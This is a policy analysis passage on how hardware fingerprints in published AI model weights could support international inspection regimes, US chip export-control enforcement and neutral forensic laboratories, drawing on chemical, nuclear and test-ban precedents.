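States also have practical reasons to hesitate. The accused may demand an inspection in return. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, which could expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. And if inspectors find nothing, a guilty state will claim it has been cleared, even when the result is weak evidence of innocence. For example, if the accuser thinks a breach is 50% likely and inspectors would find proof of a real breach only 40% of the time, finding nothing should lower the probability only to 38%.

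Forensic evidence from published weights removes one of these obstacles, because an accuser can hand over the whole analysis without exposing a source.

### What the AI proposals include

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024; reposted June 2025), a report for MIRI, relies mainly on routine monitoring. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Each data centre would keep a register of its work, and inspectors would rerun some of the jobs to check the register. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer could spread one training run over many small sites.

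Many of the technical tools that Scher and Thiergart describe do not exist yet, but they argue that giving inspectors more physical access can often make up for this. Their executive summary also recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews, but it does not name any finding that would trigger an inspection.

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, goes further. It would monitor declared clusters with on-site inspectors, cameras and power measurements, and use challenge inspections and intelligence to look for secret projects. The treaty's limits would also make some forensic findings easier to use. Nobody could keep more than sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility, and those would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training. If analysts found that a new model had taken 10^25 FLOP to train, they would have evidence of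 a breach without knowing how many chips the state had declared.

The developer could reply that it had trained the model before the treaty took effect. Under the draft treaty, any further training of such a model counts as post-training, which has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Since weights don't show when training began, the inspectorate would need a list of existing models from the treaty's first day. Developers could add unpublished models to the list by depositing hashes, without handing over the weights.

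The draft treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. If it adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that neither the accusing country nor the accused may vote, no member could vote on a dispute between the two. Each would need an automatic right to inspect the other, or the treaty would need a neutral body to screen requests.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a newer proposal on how limits on AI should end, Finke (2026) recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing. Finke does not address what should trigger an inspection, but the notice period would affect inspections because a state under suspicion might withdraw to avoid one, as North Korea tried to do in 1993. An inspection on the chemical weapons timetable, including the final report, would take less than two months, so inspectors could finish before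 the withdrawal took effect. The state could refuse them entry, but it would be violating a treaty that still bound it.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No current diplomatic initiative gives a state the right to inspect another's data centres. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

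For now, a government with a forensic finding can only ask another government to explain it, but negotiators could build inspection rights into either of two plans. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on 23 November for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

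### From a forensic report to an inspection

In the earlier example, a state has declared 20,000 H100-equivalents, all of them Hoppers, but its developer publishes a model that matches a Blackwell and probably took about 10^26 FLOP to train. Suppose that a future treaty covers rented chips as well as owned ones, that a second laboratory has reproduced the match on a physical chip and ruled out AMD, and that lineage tests have found no parent model.

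The accuser's inspection request includes the model's file hashes, the seed and thread count, both laboratories' results, and the register entry those results contradict. The treaty should name forensic analysis as acceptable evidence. Otherwise, under wording like the test ban treaty's, the accused could argue that evidence from a published file is neither monitoring data nor technical intelligence.

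The accuser also has to say where inspectors should go. A hardware fingerprint doesn't show where a model was trained, whereas a seismic network can estimate where an explosion took place. The treaty should therefore let inspectors start with the developer's records and visit other sites if the records or outside intelligence point to them.

The compute estimate can help narrow the search. If all the computation ran on Blackwell chips at 35% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would take about 32 million chip-hours, or 15,000 chips for 90 days. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 30 megawatts. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than a third of that. A longer run, or one split among several sites, would be harder to spot.

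The state gets 10 days to explain the finding, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but must preserve all relevant records from the first hour. It might produce a licence for an unpublished parent model, a contract for rented chips, or proof that the developer used one Blackwell server to create the starting weights. Inspectors could check a licence or contract with the other company, but they would need the training records to check the server claim.

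**The inspection.** If the explanation fails or can't be checked from outside, inspectors ask for:

1. the program that generated the starting weights, which they run on Hopper and Blackwell chips to see which output leads to the published model
2. checkpoints and logs from the start of training to release, with short stretches of the run that the inspectors choose and repeat
3. records of which chips did the work, along with cloud bills and electricity readings for the same months
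4. access to randomly chosen servers in the declared data centres, to compare their chips and serial numbers with the register.

The random check can be small. The declared chips would fill about 2,500 servers if each held eight H100s. If 5% of the servers actually contained Blackwells, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The published model also makes convincing records harder to fabricate. A developer could invent logs for a run on Hopper chips, but the logs would have to describe a run that produces the weights thousands of people have already downloaded, including the traces of training that began on Blackwell chips.

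| What inspectors find | What follows |
|---|---|
| A parent model from another company, confirmed by a lineage test | The fingerprint is innocent, but inspectors still have to check the later training |
| One undeclared Blackwell server, and verified logs of training on declared Hoppers | The state broke the reporting rule but did not hide a large cluster |
| Rented Blackwells abroad, confirmed by the cloud company | The register is incomplete, and the chip-hours show by how much |
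| Logs or bills for millions of undeclared Blackwell chip-hours | Undeclared chips did large-scale training |
| Undeclared Blackwells but no logs | The register is false, but the chips' use remains unknown |
| No Blackwells, and missing or withheld logs | The suspicion remains, and the state may have broken its duty to keep records or give access |

If a state obstructs the visit and inspectors find no evidence, they should report both facts rather than a clean result. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the final report must assess how much access and co-operation the state gave, so a state can't obstruct an inspection and then cite the lack of evidence in its defence.

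### Frivolous requests and trade secrets

Existing treaties deter abusive inspection requests by allowing penalties against the state that makes them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's council can consider charging that state for the inspection. The test ban treaty allows its council to suspend the state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

Requests for AI inspections could be much more numerous, because anyone can run forensic tests on hundreds of published models. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, 39 of the 55 that the test flagged were innocent. A treaty could limit requests based on false alarms by requiring a second laboratory to confirm each finding blind and by setting a maximum false-alarm rate. A state whose request met those conditions should face no penalty even if the suspicion proved wrong, because a penalty would give states one more reason never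 to request an inspection.

The more tempting abuse is to use an inspection to copy a competitor's methods. Training logs can reveal a developer's data mixture, code and failed experiments, much of which outsiders can't learn from the weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer, but the accused state can refuse the observer. The accused state also sees the draft report and can ask the inspectorate not to circulate unrelated confidential information.

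An AI treaty could adapt the chemical weapons rule that samples may be used only to detect banned substances. The developer's records would stay on an isolated computer in its building. A program agreed on by both sides would read them and report only the type of chip, the total chip-hours, the number of training tokens, and whether the repeated stretches matched, so inspectors would not see the training text or the code. The main difficulty is building a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

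Inspectors will sometimes need more information. For example, if the state says that better methods explain a low compute figure, inspectors may have to test those methods. A reasonable rule would allow a question only if its answer could change the conclusion about the suspected breach, and would let a neutral examiner settle disputes over whether it could.

### Evidence that disappears before inspectors arrive

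Five days is long enough to delete every log in a data centre, but moving the chips is harder. Fifteen thousand Blackwell chips would fill about 210 racks of 72, and each rack weighs more than a tonne. The trucks needed to move them would be visible to satellites and to anyone watching the gates.

The chemical weapons rules require the inspected state to start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. But inspectors can't search departing staff or their personal cars. That limit makes more sense for tanks of chemicals than for AI models, because an employee could carry a trillion-parameter model out on a portable drive.

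An AI treaty therefore has to protect records before anyone is under suspicion. Developers could deposit hashes of their logs and checkpoints with the inspectorate every week, so that inspectors would know if anyone later deleted or rewrote a file. The treaty could make it a breach to lose any record whose hash had been deposited, with an exception for genuine accidents, so that the inspectorate could still act if a developer destroyed evidence. Developers would also be unable to alter or destroy copies of bills and shipping records held by foreign suppliers.

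None of this protects the logs of a secret cluster, because its operator would never have deposited hashes. For such a cluster, inspectors would have to depend on outside records and on reaching the site before the operator removed the racks.

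## Using model analysis in chip export-control cases

No treaty on AI training is in force, but export controls already cover the chips. The United States can enforce these controls without entering a foreign data centre. It can question, fine or prosecute the companies that sold the chips, or cut a foreign company off from American suppliers. How much a Blackwell fingerprint helps depends on what the government must prove for each measure.

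### What US law forbids

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the chip export controls. A seller needs a BIS licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and so does a company in Malaysia that sends American chips on to China, which the law calls a re-export. The rules also cover some transfers within a single foreign country. People who have never been to the United States can therefore break these rules.

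Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in Singapore. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that had absorbed part of this requirement, and exporters then began to doubt whether they still needed a licence for such sales. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports officials' concern that Chinese companies had legally bought Blackwell servers through overseas subsidiaries while this was unclear.

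The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated on 31 May that the requirement had never lapsed. A company accused over a purchase made in the year before the guidance could still argue that it had relied on the earlier announcement. The guidance also lets genuine data-centre operators who otherwise obey the rules keep using their chips until further notice.

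For a long time, US law treated renting out chips differently from shipping them. In 2009 BIS advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving remote customers in countries to which shipping the chips required a licence. The controls did apply in some cases, such as when a supplier knew that the customer was training a model for military intelligence.

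A Chinese developer could have got access to Blackwell chips in at least four ways, and the law treats them differently:

| How the developer got access | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Bought chips that someone had smuggled into China | Illegal | Illegal |
| Bought chips for a subsidiary abroad, without a licence | Illegal according to BIS, though some officials feared otherwise | Illegal |
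| Rented smuggled chips from another company in China | The export was illegal, and so was the use if the developer knew | The same |
| Rented chips in a foreign company's data centre abroad | Generally legal | The chips' supplier needs a licence above a size limit |

The weights would look the same in all four cases, so a Blackwell match does not help an agency distinguish smuggling from renting.

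### What the government must prove

People other than the seller can also violate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of violations includes aiding someone else's violation, attempting one, conspiring to commit one, and dealing in or using goods with knowledge of a violation. Model forensics is most relevant to the last of these, because a fingerprint is evidence that a developer used a certain kind of chip. But the government would still have to prove that somebody had exported the chip illegally and that the developer knew about it.

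"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an agency can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of the facts. BIS can generally fine a company for an unlicensed export even if the company didn't know it was breaking the rules. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

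| What the government may have to prove | What the model contributes | Where the rest comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The chip was a controlled type | Strong evidence, once another laboratory has confirmed the match | Invoices and serial numbers |
| Somebody exported, re-exported or transferred it | Nothing | Shipping and customs records |
| It went to China or to a Chinese-headquartered company | Who probably used it, but not where it was or who owned it | Contracts, site visits and intelligence |
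| Nobody had a licence for it | Nothing | BIS's own files |
| The accused knew | Very little | Messages, payments and false labels |
| How many chips were involved | A wide range | Invoices, cloud bills and electricity records |

A Hopper match is almost useless in an export case. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until late 2023, and BIS can now license H200s. The Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for those licences. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, and the buyer must screen remote users. Since the two chips share a fingerprint, a match can't show whether anyone broke those conditions.

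Since DePue's report, even a developer that rented its chips legally has a motive to remove the fingerprint by overwriting its starting values, because doing so could spare it a public accusation of smuggling. It is therefore no longer reasonable to infer knowledge from the removal alone, as it would have been before the report.

### Inquiries and letters to suppliers

Asking questions requires the least evidence. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, shows how such an inquiry proceeds. According to a government account quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, while US agents and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed's sites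 and interviewed its former head, the businesswoman Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

A fingerprint could narrow a request for sales records. Kimi K3's 152-core match points to GB200 or GB300 systems, so investigators could ask Nvidia and server makers for records of those sales before July 2026 and leave out B200 sales. Because K3 is estimated to have needed at least 1,000 chips, they could start with large orders. Small orders would still be relevant, since a developer can combine chips from several buyers.

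The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular exporter that it needs a licence for something the general rules would allow. Its regulations let it do this for a named company or address. A letter works quickly and requires no public announcement. BIS has also used these letters to restrict whole products. They required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, and the H20 in 2025.

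If a cloud company's contracts showed that it served DeepSeek, a Blackwell match in DeepSeek's models would strengthen the case for a letter about that company. Without the contracts, BIS could not tell from the match which company to name.

Forensic findings may affect suppliers most by giving them notice. After November's report on DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, a server maker whose customer rents Blackwells to one of them will find it harder to claim it suspected nothing. A supplier that ignores the report's findings may be disregarding the kind of fact from which an agency can infer knowledge, even though the findings don't prove that any particular sale was illegal.

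### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that sellers need a licence to supply with specified American goods. To add an organisation, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or may well do so (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, 2025). A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, usually decides.

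Model forensics is better suited to this test than to any of the tougher measures. A Blackwell match is a specific fact that the government can explain to the company and other laboratories can check. The committee doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law, and it could even decide that legally renting thousands of Blackwells was contrary to US interests. A listing on that basis would be a policy choice more than a finding of smuggling.

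A listing would have a limited effect on a Chinese AI developer's chip supply, because sellers already need a licence to send it advanced chips. It would also restrict the company's access to other American goods and make foreign suppliers more cautious. It is less clear whether a listing would cover the company's subsidiaries, because in 2025 BIS introduced a rule extending listings to affiliates, then suspended it for a year. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

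### Fines and denial orders

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page gives the maximum civil fine as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar amount normally rises with inflation each January, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

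For AI chips, the maximum fine depends far more on the value of the transaction than on the fixed amount. Unemployment Labs assumes a price of about $70,000 per Blackwell and estimates that the largest of the clusters behind the six models cost $150–200 million. If one seller had illegally exported that whole cluster, the maximum fine would be $300–400 million. BIS would have to find the seller and get invoices to calculate the real figure.

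Recent fines have reached that order of magnitude. BIS settled with Applied Materials for $252 million over chip-making equipment and with Cadence Design Systems for $95 million, both for exports to companies on the Entity List. BIS described the Applied Materials fine as the statutory maximum, which implies transactions worth about $126 million. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, still considers the maximum too low.

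BIS can also ban a company from taking part in any transaction covered by the export rules. A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can issue one without hearing from the company first if it needs to prevent an imminent or continuing violation. A fingerprint is weak support for such an order because it is evidence about chips already in use when the model's training began, perhaps many months before its release, and doesn't show that another shipment is coming.

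### Criminal charges

A criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The US Justice Department brought several cases over AI chips in 2025 and 2026:

| Case | Accusation | Main evidence described by prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Two people sent chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia | Export records, payments from China and Hong Kong instead of from the stated buyers, messages on seized phones |
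| Florida, November 2025 | Four people exported 400 Nvidia A100s and tried to export newer chips | About $3.9 million in transfers from China, false paperwork, a front company posing as a property business |
| Texas, December 2025 | A company and its owner exported, or tried to export, H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. Both pleaded guilty | More than $50 million in transfers from China, false shipping descriptions |
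| New York, March 2026 | A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted servers to China through a South-East Asian company | Messages between the accused, and dummy servers set up to deceive inspectors |

In all four cases, prosecutors described the usual evidence of smuggling, such as payments, paperwork and messages, but no analysis of an AI model. They had little need for one. A seller's offence is complete once the chip is exported without a licence, so prosecutors don't have to prove what it computed afterwards. Even if a Chinese model contained a trace of the right type of chip, the trace wouldn't include a serial number, so prosecutors couldn't connect it to a particular shipment.

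The defendants were sellers and middlemen, some of whom US police could arrest. A case against a Chinese developer would depend much more on evidence of how the chips were used, so model forensics could help most with this kind of prosecution. But it is also the kind least likely to reach court, because the developer's staff and records would mostly be in China, which does not extradite its citizens.

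### The allegations against DeepSeek

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to the report, the smugglers installed servers in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the suppliers' inspections, then took the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China. Nvidia called such a scheme far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of one, but would follow up any tip.

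On 23 February 2026, a senior official speaking for the US government said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the United States expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

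Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to politicising trade and technology, but did not address the facts.

The fingerprint that DePue later found in both V4 models supports the official's claim about the type of chip. The claim about location matters most legally, because Blackwells in Inner Mongolia must have been exported illegally unless somebody had a licence. The only public evidence for the location is still the official's statement.

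The allegation came almost nine months before DePue's report, so it can't have been based on that report. The government might have done a similar analysis, but DeepSeek had not yet published V4, so analysts would have needed another way to get the weights. Intelligence about the data centre or the supply chain seems a more likely source. The White House also gave no source when it accused Moonshot in July.

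### The November rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule that closes much of the gap for rented chips. The rule took effect on publication three days later.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the main provision, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be in any country, because the test is where the customer or its ultimate parent is based. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly describes the provision as a limit on data centres in the embargoed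 countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres networked to work as one, so a provider can't avoid it just by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

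If the developers trained on the same type of chip used to start each model, most of the training runs for the six Blackwell models would probably have exceeded that limit. For Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Ling-3.1-flash, even the lowest chip-count estimates are above it. The most likely figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 are also above it, but their lowest estimates would be below it if the chips were B200s.

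The rule makes several other changes:

- Sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for smuggling. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Data centres and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.
- Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
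- The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The US restrictions on China's remote access to AI chips exempt recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The US government may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. The public has until 19 January to comment.

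The rule makes a Blackwell match stronger evidence of a violation, although the forensic method hasn't changed. Suppose half of the Chinese developers with Blackwells use smuggled chips and half rent them abroad. Under the old law, a genuine match would have meant about a 50% chance that somebody had broken the rules. If four fifths of the renters now use enough newly supplied chips to need a licence, and nobody has obtained one, the chance rises to 90%. The agency still wouldn't know whether to pursue a smuggler or a cloud company's supplier.

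It would also have to establish when the supplier delivered the chips and when the developer trained on them, because a model released in spring 2027 might come from a legal rental the previous autumn. The legality of earlier rentals may also be disputed, since BIS made claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

### What prompted the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to prevent companies from getting around shipment limits by renting chips in third countries. Members of Congress had been asking for such a rule for some time. The House had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access.

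A scandal at Nvidia seems to have determined when the rule was announced. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the announcement, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response. DePue's report came out on 12 November, four days before the announcement. It may have added to the pressure, but it can hardly have prompted the rule, which runs to 132 pages and which officials were already working on.

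Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. When asked about the dispute, President Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

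### Is evidence what enforcement lacks?

Trump's remark supports the argument that politics has held back enforcement more than a lack of evidence has. The Entity List is a clearer example. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a government committee approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. As of June 2026 the administration had not listed them, because it feared worsening relations with Beijing. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, so the committee had grounds for listing DeepSeek that didn't depend on which chips trained V4.

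A fingerprint would have added little to the case for that listing. The officials responsible had already decided the evidence was good enough, but their superiors declined to act on it.

The argument is weaker for the other measures. Until November, rentals were hard to punish mainly because they were generally legal, and evidence about chips could not have changed that. Criminal cases seem to need better evidence. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in November 2026 the Justice Department was still promising to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Diplomacy may also have slowed that case, but during the same period prosecutions went ahead in California, Florida, Texas and New York, in cases where the government had records and messages it could show a court.

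Public forensic evidence could still affect the politics. A president can't withhold it like an intelligence report or a committee's decision, and any laboratory with a B300 can check it. Members of Congress who want tougher controls can cite it in hearings without access to classified information. That may make inaction harder to defend, but officials who want to protect a trade truce can fairly reply that the fingerprint doesn't prove smuggling.

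## Whether intelligence agencies or an international body should do the analysis

In 2026, a US official and Unemployment Labs each said that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips. The official, whom Reuters quoted in February, gave the chips' likely location but did not say where the information came from. Anyone could check the work behind Unemployment Labs' claim in November, though it could not say where the chips were. No neutral organisation examined either claim, because none is responsible for doing so.

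### What an intelligence agency adds

An intelligence agency can investigate an unreleased model. It may have a source inside the company, intercepted messages, satellite images or a stolen copy of the weights, and it can check one kind of evidence against another. A fingerprint that a single Blackwell GPU could have left is much stronger evidence of a large training run if the agency has also intercepted an invoice for 3,000 of them. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence work has plenty of precedent and that a state may be able to do it alone.

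Agencies can also keep a test secret so that it stays useful. If an agency had discovered the hardware fingerprint before DePue did, it could have gone on identifying chips for years, because developers had no reason to remove the traces until DePue's report revealed them.

The drawback is that outsiders have to take an agency's word. When Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot in July, he cited US intelligence, according to Sizov, but published no evidence. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still warned that sanctions and blacklisting "will be on the table". Several AI experts called the distillation charge "political" and "reckless", Shen reports. DePue's findings later suggested that Kratsios may have been right about the type of chip, but in July nobody outside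 the government could tell whether he was.

### The intelligence failure over Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They based the nuclear judgement partly on Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes that could serve as centrifuge parts. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. The government also publicly cited reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Its claim about mobile germ laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector, whom German intelligence was handling and the CIA had not been able to question.

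In February 2003 the IAEA received documents about the supposed uranium deal with Niger, and it soon found that they were forgeries. On 7 March its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the UN Security Council and added that inspectors had found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq 13 days later. Searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and in 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

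A hardware fingerprint could mislead an agency the way the tubes did. The tubes existed, and so does the Blackwell layout in the six Chinese models, but either could have more than one explanation. If an agency's own chip specialists think an unusual AMD setup could explain a match, the agency should publish their doubts with the finding.

The IAEA, a neutral body, took only a few weeks to check the Niger documents. But it received them when the United States was already preparing to invade Iraq, and its correct finding did not change the decision to go to war. A neutral laboratory that analyzes AI models could also be right and have no effect, so states should agree to consult it before they impose penalties.

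### The test ban organisation's data centre

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna monitors the world for nuclear explosions, although the treaty is not yet in force. Its stations record vibrations in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and some collect radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of 321 planned stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

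The stations send their data to an international data centre. The treaty's protocol (reprinted in CTBTO 2023) requires the centre to give every member equal access to all data, raw or processed. The centre's staff estimate the place, time and size of each event, with margins of error. They then screen out events that appear to be earthquakes or otherwise non-nuclear, and publish a score for how well each event meets the screening criteria. The member states make the final judgement about what happened.

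A state can also bring its own data to the centre and ask for help identifying the source of an event. The resulting analysis counts as that state's product, but every other member can read it. This would be a good rule for model forensics. A government that suspected a model would get free expert help, but would have to share the findings with every other member, even if they cleared the accused.

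The equivalent of the centre's screening number could be a likelihood ratio for a narrow claim, such as that a Blackwell GPU generated a model's starting weights. A forensic laboratory could publish the ratio and leave states to decide whether anyone had broken a rule.

### The dispute over a Chinese nuclear test

This arrangement faced a difficult case on 6 February 2026, when a US under secretary of state accused China of secretly testing a very small nuclear weapon in June 2020. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, replied the same day that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests (CTBTO, 2026).

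Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd as saying that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time. Li concluded that the accusation was "completely groundless", according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). His conclusion didn't follow, since a test well below 500 tonnes could have escaped detection.

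On 17 February Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at the time in question, but that they were too weak for anyone to establish their cause from that data alone (CTBTO, 2026). The US claim drew on a seismic station in Kazakhstan, which ThePrint notes is part of the CTBTO's own network. Both governments were therefore relying on the same organisation to support opposite conclusions.

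The dispute has gone no further. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, wrote that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, points out that the CTBTO can't investigate further because the treaty's procedures for inspections and for questioning the accused don't yet apply.

An AI laboratory should expect developers to use its reports in the same way. If the laboratory finds no Blackwell fingerprint in a model, the developer will probably claim to have been cleared. The laboratory should therefore publish the test's miss rate next to every negative result, including the miss rate for developers who try to remove the fingerprint.

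The CTBTO also depends on its members for data and money. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes a US complaint that China frequently blocked data from the stations on its territory. Only 42 of the 89 states that host stations or laboratories have an agreement in force with the organisation on how to run them. Its members also froze its budget for 2026 and 2027 while some of its equipment was wearing out. Published weights are much harder to withhold than seismic data, because the laboratory analysing the models can keep its own copies. But the laboratory would still depend on states and companies for training logs, chip records and any unreleased models.

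### Using secrets that members supply

The IAEA has experience with intelligence from its members. In 2005 the United States showed it documents that appeared to describe Iranian research on nuclear weapons. Iran called them forgeries. The IAEA had much of the material only in electronic form, and in 2008 it told its board that it was not allowed to give Iran copies. Iran therefore had to answer the accusation without being able to examine all the evidence properly.

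By November 2011 the agency had more than a thousand pages of documents, as well as information from over ten member states and from its own investigations. It judged this material credible overall. In December 2015, ten years after the first documents, it concluded in its final assessment that Iran had run a co-ordinated effort before the end of 2003 to develop the means to build a bomb.

The IAEA moved faster when it had a tip about where to take samples. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the following February and found particles of processed uranium. The agency could then base its questions to Iran on its own measurements instead of Israel's claims.

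A tip about a published model could lead to a result even sooner, because the laboratory can download the file or take it from its archive. It doesn't have to know who supplied the tip or why.

Weights stolen by a spy are much harder for a neutral body to use than published weights. A state could train a model on Nvidia Blackwell chips itself and claim to have taken it from a Chinese company. A lineage match with the company's published models would not prove the claim, since anyone can build on those models. An early checkpoint would be better evidence if the neutral body could show that further training turns it into the published model. Without a link like this, the body should treat stolen weights as a lead.

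### Measuring without accusing

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, sends samples from its investigations to laboratories that its members run. To qualify, a laboratory must do well in repeated tests on samples whose contents it doesn't know, and it fails a test if it reports a chemical that isn't there. At least two of these laboratories analyse each sample that inspectors send off-site.

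In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a nerve agent and asked the OPCW to check. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and in April the organisation announced that designated laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification. The OPCW did not say in its published summary who had made the poison. Britain blamed Russia, relying partly on its own intelligence.

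Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical agent. The OPCW replied that it had deliberately put a related substance in a control sample to check the laboratory's work. A laboratory that analyzes AI models and mixes forged or harmless ones into its tests should explain this publicly before its first case, or somebody may present a control result as a suppressed finding.

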